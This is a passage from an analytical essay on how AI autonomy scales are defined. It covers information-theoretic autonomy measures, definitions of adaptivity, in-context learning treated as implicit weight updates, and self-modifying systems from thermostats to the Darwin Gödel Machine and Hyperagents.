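Covrigaru and Lindsay's first argument threatens the ladder less than it seems to, because it uses "deterministic" in a different sense. They mean that the complete physical state of a dog and its surroundings fixes what the dog does next. Simmler and Frischknecht consider the input an observer gives and the output the observer gets. If someone whistles twice, the dog may come the first time and ignore the second whistle. Its output is then indeterminate in Simmler and Frischknecht's sense, even if every cell in its brain obeys exact laws.

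Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest that autonomous systems tend to look indeterminate because a system that is somewhat independent of its surroundings has to be selective about which inputs it responds to and when. The same stimulus may therefore produce a response at one time and not at another. They admit that ordinary computers are selective in this way too, for instance when they don't respond to the keyboard.

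The argument about randomness is a stronger objection to using output indeterminacy as a criterion. If the bank with the secret loan formula started adding a random number to each score, the system would move up from level 2 to level 3, but nobody would say it had become better at governing itself.

Farnsworth, in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, disagrees with Covrigaru and Lindsay about determinism but agrees with them about randomness. Farnsworth's requirements for free will include that more than one option must have some probability of happening, and that the agent must have an internal way of choosing that is not merely random. Free will is more demanding than technical autonomy, but the second requirement suggests improving the criterion by counting variation in the output only if it comes from such an internal way of choosing.

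### Measuring the system's own contribution

In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed a formula for autonomy that combines two conditions. The environment must not determine the system's next state, and the system's current state must help determine it. A coin flip meets the first condition but not the second.

The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of X have probabilities *p*, then H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that everyone already knows has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Y. With Sₙ for the system's state at step *n* and Eₙ for the environment's, the measure is:

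Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

This is the conditional mutual information between the system's current and next states, and it equals a difference between two entropies:

Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The first entropy is how uncertain the system's next state is to an observer who knows the environment now and for the past *m* steps. The second is how uncertain it remains once the observer also knows the system's current state. The difference is zero if the environment fixes the next state, because both entropies are then zero. It is also zero if knowing the current state does not help predict the next one, because the two entropies are then equal.

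Three machines that each store a single bit show how this works. A coin flip takes a new random value at every step. A relay copies its input. A toggle starts at a random value and switches to the other value at every step after that.

| Machine | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given its own state as well | Aₘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Relay | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
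| Toggle | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The coin flip scores zero, although its output is as indeterminate as one bit can be. This corrects the error in the ladder's ranking of the bank. The relay also scores zero, which is right because it only passes on what it receives.

But the toggle scores 1 bit, the most a one-bit machine can get. A car's hazard light is a toggle, and it is about as automatic as a device can be. It scores well because an observer cannot tell from its surroundings whether the light is on, while its current state determines the next one. A memory cell that keeps a random starting value forever would also score 1 bit. In the short research report *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. A machine with a high score carries forward information that an observer could not get from its surroundings, but it need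 not use that information for anything.

The toggle's score also depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows that it started at 0 and can count the steps, its next state is certain and its score falls to zero. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) removes this dependence on the time step by using the long-run share of time a system spends in each state. The toggle spends half its time in each state, so it scores 1 bit wherever it started. This is another form of the "same input" problem, because the assessor has to decide whether to count the time step as part of what the observer knows.

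A chatbot's score depends on similar choices. Suppose the prompt is the environment, the text written so far is the system's state, and each new word is a step. If the software draws words at random, Aₘ equals the entropy of the text so far, so the score rises with each uncertain word. If the software always picks the most probable word and its arithmetic is repeatable, the prompt determines the whole text and the score is zero. Randomness raises the score only when the system keeps a random choice and builds on it. Longer replies would therefore tend to score higher, though length is a strange reason to call a chatbot more autonomous.

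### Where the formula runs into trouble

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues recommend Aₘ for systems that cannot influence their environment. A toggle with an indicator lamp shows why. If the lamp counts as part of the environment, an observer can use it to read the toggle's current state and predict the next state. Aₘ then falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the lamp has no effect on the toggle.

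For a system that fully controls its environment, they propose leaving the environment out:

A∗ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

This restores the toggle's 1 bit, with or without the lamp. But it can also count regularities that come from outside the system. Suppose a relay's input is 0 or 1 equally often and stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. The relay's current state then predicts its next one fairly well, and A∗ is about 0.53 bits, although the relay is only copying its input.

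Many systems both influence their environment and respond to it, so neither version clearly applies. Watching such a system may not reveal whether the system or its environment caused a pattern. If assessors know how the parts interact, they can use a causal version of the measure, which relies on interventions. Forcing the lamp on or off would not change the toggle, so the lamp should not be credited with the pattern.

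Interventions do not settle every case. For example, suppose a light has one button, which turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The light's next state depends on both its current state and whether someone presses the button, and neither alone determines it. If there is a 50% chance of a press at each step, Aₘ is 1 bit but A∗ is 0.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the same logical function as their standard example of such joint action. Ingel and colleagues divide the information more finely, separating what the system's state contributes alone from what it contributes only in combination with the environment. The toggle's bit comes entirely from its state alone, while the push-button light's comes entirely from the combination. This division is an improvement, but it does not settle how much credit a machine should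 get for joint action.

Anyone scoring a system must also choose the boundary between it and its environment. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither Aₘ nor A∗ falls when part of the environment becomes part of the system. For example, a relay that copies a toggle has an Aₘ of zero by itself, but the relay and the toggle together score 1 bit. A supplier could therefore raise a product's score by describing more of the surrounding equipment as part of it. To identify biological individuals, Krakauer and colleagues widen the boundary until doing so no longer improves the prediction of the system's future.

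These measures are still being researched. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes information measures for two similar ideas, under-determination and self-determination, and tests them on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules with no element of chance. Anything autonomous in the grid would therefore have to be autonomous in Covrigaru and Lindsay's deterministic sense.

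### Ninety-seven agents with the same skill

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared a range of such measures on agents that were all good at the same kind of task. The agents were small simulated networks with at most four internal units, evolved by mutation and selection to follow a path with symbols for left and right turns. Every unit was deterministic, and the networks did not change during an agent's life.

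In the easiest condition, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, with two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so agents benefited from finding out what a symbol meant and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions in each condition and analysed the agents that completed every training path, which were 50 in the easiest condition, 31 with two changing symbols and 16 with four.

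Albantakis calculated Aₘ with the last four sensor readings in place of the environment. Because the agents were deterministic, the second entropy in the formula was zero, so the score was the uncertainty left by the sensor readings. It was close to 0 bits in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied very little between agents in the same condition. Albantakis thinks the bit in the two-symbol condition is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, since one bit is enough to store which of two symbols means left. The four-symbol condition did not produce higher scores, perhaps because none of its agents used both of the sensors needed to distinguish all four symbols.

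If so, an observer could give such an agent the same recent sensor readings in two trials and see it turn left in one and right in the other. The answer to Simmler and Frischknecht's question would be that the agent's output is indeterminate, although no part of the agent behaves randomly.

Albantakis points out that the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the past, because the remembered bit originally came from the environment. With a long enough history, Aₘ might measure only random noise from the system's own parts, which is close to what the formula was supposed to exclude. But Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory lets a system respond to more than its immediate surroundings.

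For the causal version, Albantakis considered what each network would do from every possible state, including states it never reached while following the paths. The scores now varied substantially between agents in the same condition, and their correlation with the observational scores was 0.70. Another measure, of how far an agent's internal units rather than its sensors caused its movements, also varied widely and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Two agents that follow the same paths equally well can therefore rank in opposite orders on different measures.

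Albantakis concludes that systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A test that compares only inputs and outputs cannot detect such differences. The causal measures can, but they require complete knowledge of how every state leads to the next. That was feasible for agents with at most 12 units, counting sensors and motors, which have no more than 2¹² = 4,096 states, but no assessor could do the same for a large language model.

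## Adaptivity as a criterion

Simmler and Frischknecht's test for adaptivity is whether a system can learn from its experience. The learning car passes this test and the fixed car fails it. But the fixed car can also drive differently in the wet if its engineers wrote a rule for wet roads. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which of several abilities the word refers to.

### Four abilities with one name

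Suppose a car brakes earlier when roads are slippery. It may be following a rule an engineer wrote in advance, such as keeping a gap of 2 seconds in normal weather and 2.4 seconds below freezing. The car's response then depends on the context, but the rule never changes.

The car might instead have a memory. It records the bend where it skidded on Monday and slows down there on Tuesday. Only its stored data have changed, not its program.

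A system might instead update its parameters, as the learning car does. If the car's update rule increases the gap *k* after each skid, the car brakes earlier on every road, including ones it has never driven.

People also call a system adaptive if it copes with change nobody foresaw. Coping is a result, whereas preset rules, memory and parameter updates are mechanisms that may or may not produce it. Suppose a lorry spills cooking oil on the road in July. A rule about freezing temperatures won't help, and the car has no record of skidding there. It might still cope if it has a good preset rule for wheel slip, but the ability to update its parameters might not help, because it could crash before it learned anything.

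Under Simmler and Frischknecht's criterion, parameter updates count as adaptivity, but preset rules don't because they use no experience. Memory is a borderline case. A car that uses memory to slow down at a bend has surely learned something, but their level 4 describes a system that changes its "behavior base", which sounds like more than adding an entry to a list. Gipiškis and colleagues also require learning, so memory is a borderline case on their scale too. Gaggioli and colleagues require only that a system modify its behaviour in response to users or surroundings. Read literally, this includes windscreen wipers that speed up in heavy rain. None of the three scales requires a system to handle unforeseen situations.

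### INSYTE's six levels

The INSYTE framework by Porter and colleagues includes a scale for adaptiveness, which they define as a system's ability to achieve its objectives despite uncertainty and change encountered in operation. Their examples include parts of an automated driving system and several versions of CLARA, a telephone assistant that checks on patients, for instance after surgery.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
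|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works only in a controlled environment without uncertainty or change | A quality-control system that finds known defects under standard conditions |
| 1 | Reacts to one type of uncertainty with a few preset tactics | Scripted CLARA, which repeats or rephrases a question after an unclear answer |
| 2 | Reacts to several known types with several preset tactics | Emergency braking, which uses fixed thresholds for obstacles and sudden stops |
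| 3 | Handles a few foreseen types with preset and dynamic tactics, sometimes in advance | CLARA with a language model and fixed rules, which chats with the patient briefly and then returns to its next task |
| 4 | Proactively handles multiple foreseen types, with many dynamic tactics | Motorway overtaking, which predicts what other drivers intend and replans its path |
| 5 | Handles a wide range of foreseen types, reacts to multiple unforeseen ones, and learns to cope better over time | Driving through intersections, with updates after unfamiliar traffic patterns |

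A dynamic tactic is one the system works out during operation instead of selecting from a list. Preset rules are therefore enough for levels 1 and 2, and learning is not part of the definitions until level 5.

The worked examples don't follow the definitions exactly. One version of a solar farm inspection robot uses predefined rules to react to new obstacles, changing light and sensor faults. This matches the definition of level 2, but Porter and colleagues put it at level 3. The next version can update its machine-learned models after each inspection and gets level 4. A version of CLARA that is a single language model following a prompt also gets level 4, although its description doesn't mention weights changing in operation. The score therefore doesn't show whether a system's parameters change.

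A system can score high on adaptiveness and still depend on people. The intersection component gets level 5 but needs frequent human intervention because its surroundings are so complex. A lower score can be deliberate. The CLARA version with fixed rules scores below the one that relies on a language model alone, but its designers can check the rule-based parts more easily.

The word "unforeseen" causes a further problem because it depends on what the designers anticipated. Two cars might respond identically to spilled oil, but the oil is unforeseen only for the car whose engineers hadn't thought of it. A design team that anticipated more hazards would therefore make level 5 harder to reach.

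### Grading by the uncertainty a system can handle

Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, avoids the question of what designers foresaw and also leaves the mechanism out. On this definition, autonomy is always relative to particular goals and particular uncertainties. A system has it if it can reach every one of those goals despite all of those uncertainties and with no outside help. The level of autonomy is a product:

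L = M_G × M_U

M_G measures the goals the system achieves, and M_U measures the uncertainties under which it achieves them. Uncertainty matters because without it an engineer could program every action ahead of time.

Cruise control is meant to hold a car at a steady speed. An ordinary version uses fixed feedback, which means it measures how far the speed is from the target and adjusts the throttle by a set formula. This works on moderate slopes but may fail on steep ones. An adaptive controller also adjusts the formula when the car responds differently than expected, perhaps because it is towing a heavy trailer. Antsaklis ranks adaptive control above fixed feedback because it can handle larger changes in the system's parameters.

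Antsaklis credits adaptation only for its results, and other mechanisms can earn the same credit. A smart thermostat, for example, ranks above a simple one because its users have to intervene less. It has sensors that detect whether anyone is at home, and a preset rule could do the rest. By the same reasoning, a car that doesn't learn but has good rules for ice, fog and gravel would outrank a learning car that so far copes only with dry roads. Simmler and Frischknecht would rank the learning car higher.

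The uncertainty measure is probably more useful to someone deciding which car to take over a mountain pass, but it is less useful to a crash investigator, who needs to know whether the software has changed since the accident.

Two systems are easy to compare if they have the same goals and one handles everything the other does and more. If one car can handle ice and the other fog, someone has to decide how much weight to give each ability. Antsaklis acknowledges that measurement is difficult, especially when the goals also differ, and illustrates the formula with assigned numbers for the six driving levels.

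In this illustration the goal score is 10 at every level. The uncertainty score is 0.1 at Level 0 and 2 at Level 1, then rises by 2 per level to 10 at Level 5. Multiplying the two gives autonomy scores of 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Antsaklis also proposes dividing the goal score by the amount of intervention needed. With intervention scores of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.1 for Levels 0 to 5, the results are 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 and 100. A Level 4 car therefore scores 80 by one calculation and 5 by the other. The levels rank in the same order either way, but the distances between them depend entirely on the scores chosen.

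### A change in the rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004) define adaptability as a system's ability to change the rules by which it changes state, without mentioning goals or success. It is one of three conditions they proposed for determining when an artificial system counts as an agent, and in particular as a moral agent. The system must also respond to a stimulus by changing state and be able to change state without a stimulus.

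They add that all three conditions hold only at a given level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable variables chosen to describe the system. Whether the learning car is adaptive depends on that choice.

Let *x* be a device's state, *u* its input and *p* its parameters. A prime marks the value at the next step:

x′ = f(x, u, p)

p′ = U(p, x, u)

The function *f* determines what the device does next, and *U* is the update rule. For the learning car, *x* is whether the brakes are on, *u* is the gap to the vehicle in front and whether the wheels are slipping, and *p* is the braking parameter *k*. The car brakes if the gap is below *k*. Suppose it adds 0.1 to *k* whenever the wheels slip. If *k* starts at 2, the car does not brake at a gap of 2.2 seconds, but after four slips *k* is 2.4 and the car brakes at that gap.

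To an observer who can see the gap, the slipping and the brakes, but not *k*, the rule has changed from "brake below 2 seconds" to "brake below 2.4 seconds", so the car is adaptable at this level of abstraction.

Now suppose the observer can see *k* too and treats it as part of the state. Write *s* for the pair (*x*, *p*). The two equations combine into one:

s′ = F(s, u) = (f(x, u, p), U(p, x, u))

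The rule *F* never changes. "Brake if the gap is below *k*, and add 0.1 to *k* after each slip" described the car correctly on its first day and still does after four slips. At this level of abstraction the car is not adaptable, although it is the same car on the same roads. Randomness would not change this, since *F* would then give fixed probabilities for the next state. Even a system that changes its own update rule follows a fixed *F* if the observer counts that rule as part of the state.

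Any device with a memory can look adaptable to an observer who leaves the memory out of the device's state. Some pocket calculators, for example, repeat the last operation when the user presses = again. After 5 + 3 = 8, pressing = gives 11. After 12 − 4 = 8, pressing = gives 4. To an observer who sees only the display and the = key, the rule seems to have changed from adding 3 to subtracting 4 because of how the person used the device. Simmler and Frischknecht use a simple calculator as their example of the lowest level of autonomy.

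### Fixing the level of abstraction first

Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can say whether a system is adaptable until they have fixed the level of abstraction. Once people agree on the variables, they should also agree on the answer. If the variables are the gap, the slipping and the brakes, the learning car is adaptable and a car with *k* frozen at 2 is not. This rule is useful in an argument because it stops people from changing the description halfway through.

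It works less well for the car with the preset winter rule. An observer using the same variables sees this car ignore a 2.2-second gap in summer but brake at the same gap in winter. The car looks adaptable, even though an engineer wrote both responses in advance. Adding temperature to the variables corrects the mistake, but if *k* were added as well, the learning car would no longer count as adaptable.

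To get the expected answers, the observer has to include the temperature and leave out *k*. These variables are chosen because people already think of the temperature as part of the car's circumstances and of *k* as part of its rule. Fixing the level of abstraction makes that judgement explicit, but someone still has to make it. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a chapter critical of Floridi and Sanders, similarly describes their moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction.

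A defender could reply that the purpose of the description settles which variables to use. A passenger and a software engineer want to know different things, so they can reasonably get different answers. But a ladder is supposed to compare systems, and if each supplier chose its own variables, two identical cars could get different levels. Whoever publishes a ladder would have to specify the variables for everyone, for example everything a user could observe about the system and its surroundings.

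With those variables, the learning car counts as adaptable and the winter-rule car does not, but the calculator still counts as adaptable because its user cannot see the stored operation. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) restates Floridi and Sanders's condition as the ability to learn from past interactions and refine behaviour over time. This would exclude the calculator, which does not improve with use. But "refine" implies a standard for what counts as better, and the same typology notes that Floridi and Sanders's account does not include goals. Using the restated condition would therefore require adding them, as Antsaklis does.

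### A frozen model that improves during a conversation

Language models with frozen weights often get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) measured it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six tasks such as giving the opposite of a word or adding 7 to a number. Without examples, the model got at most 3% right on any task, usually because it repeated the input. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 89%, with no change to its weights.

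Some of that improvement is less impressive than it looks. The prompt without examples contained only the word or number and a request for output, so it didn't specify the task. Skianis and Likas cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that much of the benefit of examples comes from showing the format and the range of possible answers. The examples may have indicated which of the model's existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it a new one. That could still count as adaptivity, because a person who works out from a few examples what a colleague wants has also changed their behaviour in response to experience.

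In the notation above, let *x* be the conversation so far, *u* the latest message and *p* the weights. The model is frozen, so p′ = p. An observer who counts the conversation as part of the state sees a fixed rule, but a user who looks only at the latest message and the reply sees the rule change. After examples of adding 7, the message "8" should get the reply 15, and after examples of doubling, it should get 16. The calculator example works the same way, with a far smaller memory.

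Simmler and Frischknecht describe level 4 systems as learning systems whose output and steps can be "permanently adapted". A frozen model loses what it picks up from a conversation when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. If level 4 requires permanent adaptation, the model stays at level 3, however much it improves during the conversation.

### Can context count as a change of weights?

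The case for calling such a model adaptive would be stronger if reading a prompt amounted to changing the weights, and *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one sense it does.

Most language models consist of a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens with the current one, followed by a small neural network that processes the result. The context reaches this network only through the attention layer. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the current token alone, a_C its output when the context is present, and *W* the first table of weights in the network. With the context, the network starts by calculating W a_C. It would get the same result without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where:

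ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Adding W a then gives W a_C, as required. For example, if W, a and a_C are the single numbers 4, 2 and 3, the context changes the result from 8 to 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, so the new weight is 6, and multiplying it by the original input of 2 also gives 12.

The formula requires that *a* is not zero. In this simple form, it also assumes a single block without skip connections, which are links that carry a layer's input past the layer. Dherin and colleagues extend it to stacks of blocks with skip connections, where the context also changes a second set of parameters. The update always has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Many other updates would give the same result, but this one changes the weights the least.

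Dherin and colleagues show that two calculations have the same output. The computer performs only one of them, so they call the update "implicit". They also note that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network therefore undergoes the same kind of implicit update, so the equivalence alone cannot show that a model is learning.

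The same rewriting applies to the winter-rule car. Below freezing, it behaves exactly like a car that ignores temperature and whose *k* someone has just changed from 2 to 2.4. Nobody would conclude from this that the winter-rule car learns. In both cases, the rewriting moves something from the input or the state into the parameters, reversing the combined-state derivation.

Dherin and colleagues support their algebra with an experiment. They trained a transformer to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt, then compared its implicit weight updates with ordinary training on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. For this model, reading examples in the prompt had much the same effect as training on them, although the task was far simpler than language.

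### Where the equivalence stops

The implicit update depends on the current token, so the model needs a new one for every token it processes. In the learning car, by contrast, once *k* has risen to 2.4, the same value applies to every gap. Dherin and colleagues tried to combine the updates for many tokens into a single lasting one. In a one-layer model, the combined update came closer to the effect of the context as they included more sample inputs, but it remained an approximation.

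*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) soon extended the exact result to more realistic models. It covers every position in the text, later blocks, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many models use. The extension covers only one step of text generation, and each position still needs its own update.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for whole models built like Google's Gemma. In a test with one prompt on Gemma 3, the model with altered weights and no prompt produced the same text as the original model with the prompt, but the weights had to be recalculated for every token. The paper also notes that infinitely many different updates would give the same output. There is therefore no fact about which weights the prompt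 "really" changed, whereas anyone with access to the learning car's software can look up *k*.

Skianis and Likas tested whether the change could last. They wrote a fixed rank-one update based on Dherin and colleagues' formula into their small model, then removed the examples from the prompt. Average accuracy was 13%, compared with 89% with the examples. They had tuned only the layer and the size of the update, so a better version might be more accurate.

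The researchers also had leading AI models edit the small model's weights directly, and the completed edits averaged between 88% and 93% accuracy. But the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%, while the original model with examples still got 89%. When the editing models were told that four wordings would count, average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%. A weight change can match the effect of context on one wording of an input and fail on another with the same meaning.

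Some systems write their context into their weights. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies methods that train a model on a text during use and then remove the text from the prompt. The training changes a subset of the weights, called fast weights, which the operator can reset afterwards. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on single invented facts, such as the registry code of a fictional wharf, and then asked about them. With the standard method, the model answered 1.5% of the questions correctly, far worse than when the fact was in the prompt.

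Wang and colleagues raised this to 75.6% by giving each text an identifier during training and, when asking the question, telling the model to use the text with that identifier. Having the information in the weights was necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. An assessor who defined adaptivity as a change of weights would count the model that scored 1.5% as adaptive and the frozen model that read the sentence as not adaptive. That is backwards if the criterion is meant to reflect how well a system responds to new information.

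Weight changes still matter for reproducing a reply. If the weights were changing during use, an investigator needs the conversation, the software's settings, and either a copy of the weights from that moment or a complete record of the updates. When an operator resets fast weights, their earlier values are lost unless someone has saved them.

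## Self-reconfiguration as the mark of the top level

Some authors treat a system's ability to alter itself, for example by updating its weights during use, as a sign of the highest autonomy. Gaggioli and colleagues describe three ways for people and AI to create things together. In the closest, which they call symbiosis, person and machine form a single creative unit. They place symbiotic systems at autonomy levels 4 and 5, partly because these systems can "recursively reconfigure their own parameters" as the interaction develops.

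Their main illustration is an imagined composer, Sofia, who wears a brain-computer interface that reads her neural activity. When she imagines a melody, the AI turns the signals into music and adds its own ideas, which affect what she imagines next. It keeps recalibrating its model of her throughout. Gaggioli and colleagues say that symbiosis is still largely theoretical, but they give one real example, a dress that moves and lights up according to the wearer's brain activity. However, a fixed mapping from signals to movements could do that, and their description doesn't mention any parameters changing.

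Gaggioli and colleagues also call symbiotic systems transparent, because explanation and visualisation tools show users how the output comes about. This conflicts with the ladder they cite, in which levels 4 and 5 are opaque. The conflict may arise partly because "transparent" has two senses. They seem to want a device that feels as natural as a familiar instrument, and a violinist can play without being able to trace the physics of the strings. But if Sofia could trace how her brain signals became music, the original ladder would have no level for the system.

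The word "recursively" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system adjusts its parameters repeatedly, each time starting from the last result, or that it changes how it adjusts them, which is a much stronger claim. The continuous recalibration in Sofia's case requires only repeated adjustment.

### What a system can change about itself

Self-reconfiguration covers several kinds of change:

- Parameters: the learning car raises its braking gap *k* after a skid.
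- Components: a coding agent writes itself a better tool for editing files.
- Goals: a car starts to put saving fuel ahead of arriving on time.
- The update rule: a system changes how it will make later changes.
- Copies: a program creates another instance of itself, which may leave the original exactly as it was.

A system that reconfigures itself need not improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-level classification by Yampolskiy (2015). At the lowest level, self-modification, a system changes itself but does not necessarily perform better. The example is a polymorphic virus, a malicious program that varies its own code as it spreads so that security software won't recognise it. At the next level, weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed procedure. At the third, strong recursive self-improvement, it also gets better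 at improving itself.

The virus, the learning car and a program that redesigns its own learning method all modify themselves, so asking only whether a system modifies itself would not distinguish them.

### Three thermostats

A thermostat is a simple way to show what recursion adds. Suppose a house should reach 20°C by 7:00 each morning, and heating it takes 100 minutes.

A fixed thermostat turns the heating on at 6:00 every day. The house isn't warm until 7:40, but the thermostat never changes its start time.

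A self-adjusting thermostat measures how late the house gets warm and starts earlier the next day by half that delay. After a delay of 40 minutes, it starts 20 minutes earlier, at 5:40, and the house is warm at 7:20. The delay halves every day. The thermostat changes a parameter, its starting time, but always by the same rule.

A rule-changing thermostat also adjusts the fraction. It doubles the fraction when the house warms up late two mornings in a row, or early two mornings in a row, and halves it when the house warms up late one morning and early the next, or the reverse. On the second morning the house warms up late again, by 20 minutes, so the thermostat doubles the fraction from a half to one. The next morning it starts a full 20 minutes earlier, at 5:20, and the house is warm on time.

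| Morning | Fixed | Self-adjusting | Rule-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:40 | 7:40 | 7:40 |
| 2 | 7:40 | 7:20 | 7:20 |
| 3 | 7:40 | 7:10 | 7:00 |
| 4 | 7:40 | 7:05 | 7:00 |

In symbols, let *m* be the number of minutes of heating before 7:00, *d* the delay and *g* the fraction, with primes for the next values as before:

m′ = m + g′d

g′ = V(g, d, previous d)

The fixed thermostat uses neither equation, so its order of self-modification is zero. The self-adjusting thermostat uses the first equation with *g* fixed at ½, which makes it first-order. The rule-changing thermostat uses both equations, which makes it second-order. After the second morning, *V* doubles *g* to 1, so m′ = 80 + 1 × 20 = 100, which is what the house needs.

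But *V* itself never changes. An engineer could add a rule that sometimes replaces doubling with tripling, and this new rule would then be the fixed one. However many orders the engineer adds, some outermost rule stays as it was. (An observer who counts *m* and *g* as part of the thermostat's state sees a single fixed rule anyway, as with the learning car.)

A higher order doesn't guarantee better results. If a cold night made the house warm up late a third time, the fraction would rise to two, and the thermostat would probably start too early the next day. The extra order also doesn't let the thermostat choose a different temperature. Still, the thermostat recursively reconfigures its own parameters, in the stronger sense, with a few lines of code. That isn't enough for level 5, the top of Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, because the thermostat is also traceable and closed.

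### Engineers call it automation

A self-tuning controller, a design from the 1970s, has two loops. In a ship's autopilot, the inner loop turns the rudder when the ship drifts off course. The outer loop uses recent data to estimate how strongly the ship responds to the rudder, and recalculates the autopilot's settings to match. A loaded tanker turns more sluggishly than an empty one, so without the outer loop the crew would have to retune the autopilot after every port. The method of estimating and recalculating stays fixed, as in the self-adjusting thermostat.

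Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, describes a drawback of a controller of this type that compensates for wear. Once the controller has adapted to worn parts, it has lost the settings that suited new ones. If a mechanic replaces the parts, it has to adapt back slowly, so in practice someone resets it.

Components can change too. In 2001 IBM began promoting "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. IBM wanted computer systems to configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves under policies set by administrators. The software monitors the system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. If a server fails, for example, the software might move its work to another machine and restart the failed one. Data centres now do this routinely,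 and their operators usually call it automation.

Lodwich thinks industry in general is moving from "autonomous" back to "automatic", because manufacturers do not want products that can escape their operators' control. I would not rely on this source alone, since it is an opinion piece that also repeats the false claim that vaccines cause autism, but SAE International's rejection of "autonomous" for cars is consistent with the trend it describes.

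The ordinary name "automatic control" reflects something about these machines, since the autopilot retunes itself to hold a course that somebody else chose. A defender of the ladders could fairly reply that the name proves little, because engineers settled on it long before anyone ranked machines by technical autonomy.

### A program that edits its own code

Recent AI systems can change far more of themselves than an autopilot can. The theoretical idea goes back to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof, which is impossible to obtain in practice for most changes to a real AI system, with a program that makes the change and tests the result.

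A search loop starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent examines logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it. The loop then tests the new version and stores it in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. Versions with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be picked, but weak versions can be picked too, because a change that lowers the score may still lead to something better.

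After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human developer might have made many of the same changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and picking the best.

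Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the benchmarks and the search loop fixed. The gains came from changes to the code around the model, and they carried over when the team switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

The agents may also have become better at editing, since progress tapered off early when the original agent made all the edits throughout the run. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more than a first-order system because each changed agent helps determine the next change. But every agent followed a handwritten procedure for working out what to improve, and no agent could alter it.

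### Editing the editor

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction by putting the part that does the task and the part that does the editing into one program, which can rewrite all of its own code. They note that adding a separate program to improve the editing part would only move the problem up a level, as with the thermostats.

The new system did about as well as the old one on coding, and its Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and its accuracy on papers it had not seen rose from 0% to 71%, though the 0% is misleading because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Its score for designing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot during training, rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

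The Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well on these two tasks, scoring 59% and 0.348, after the researchers rewrote its fixed instructions by hand for each. The differences were not statistically significant. Letting the system change its own rule therefore saved people some work but did not clearly produce better results than having people change it.

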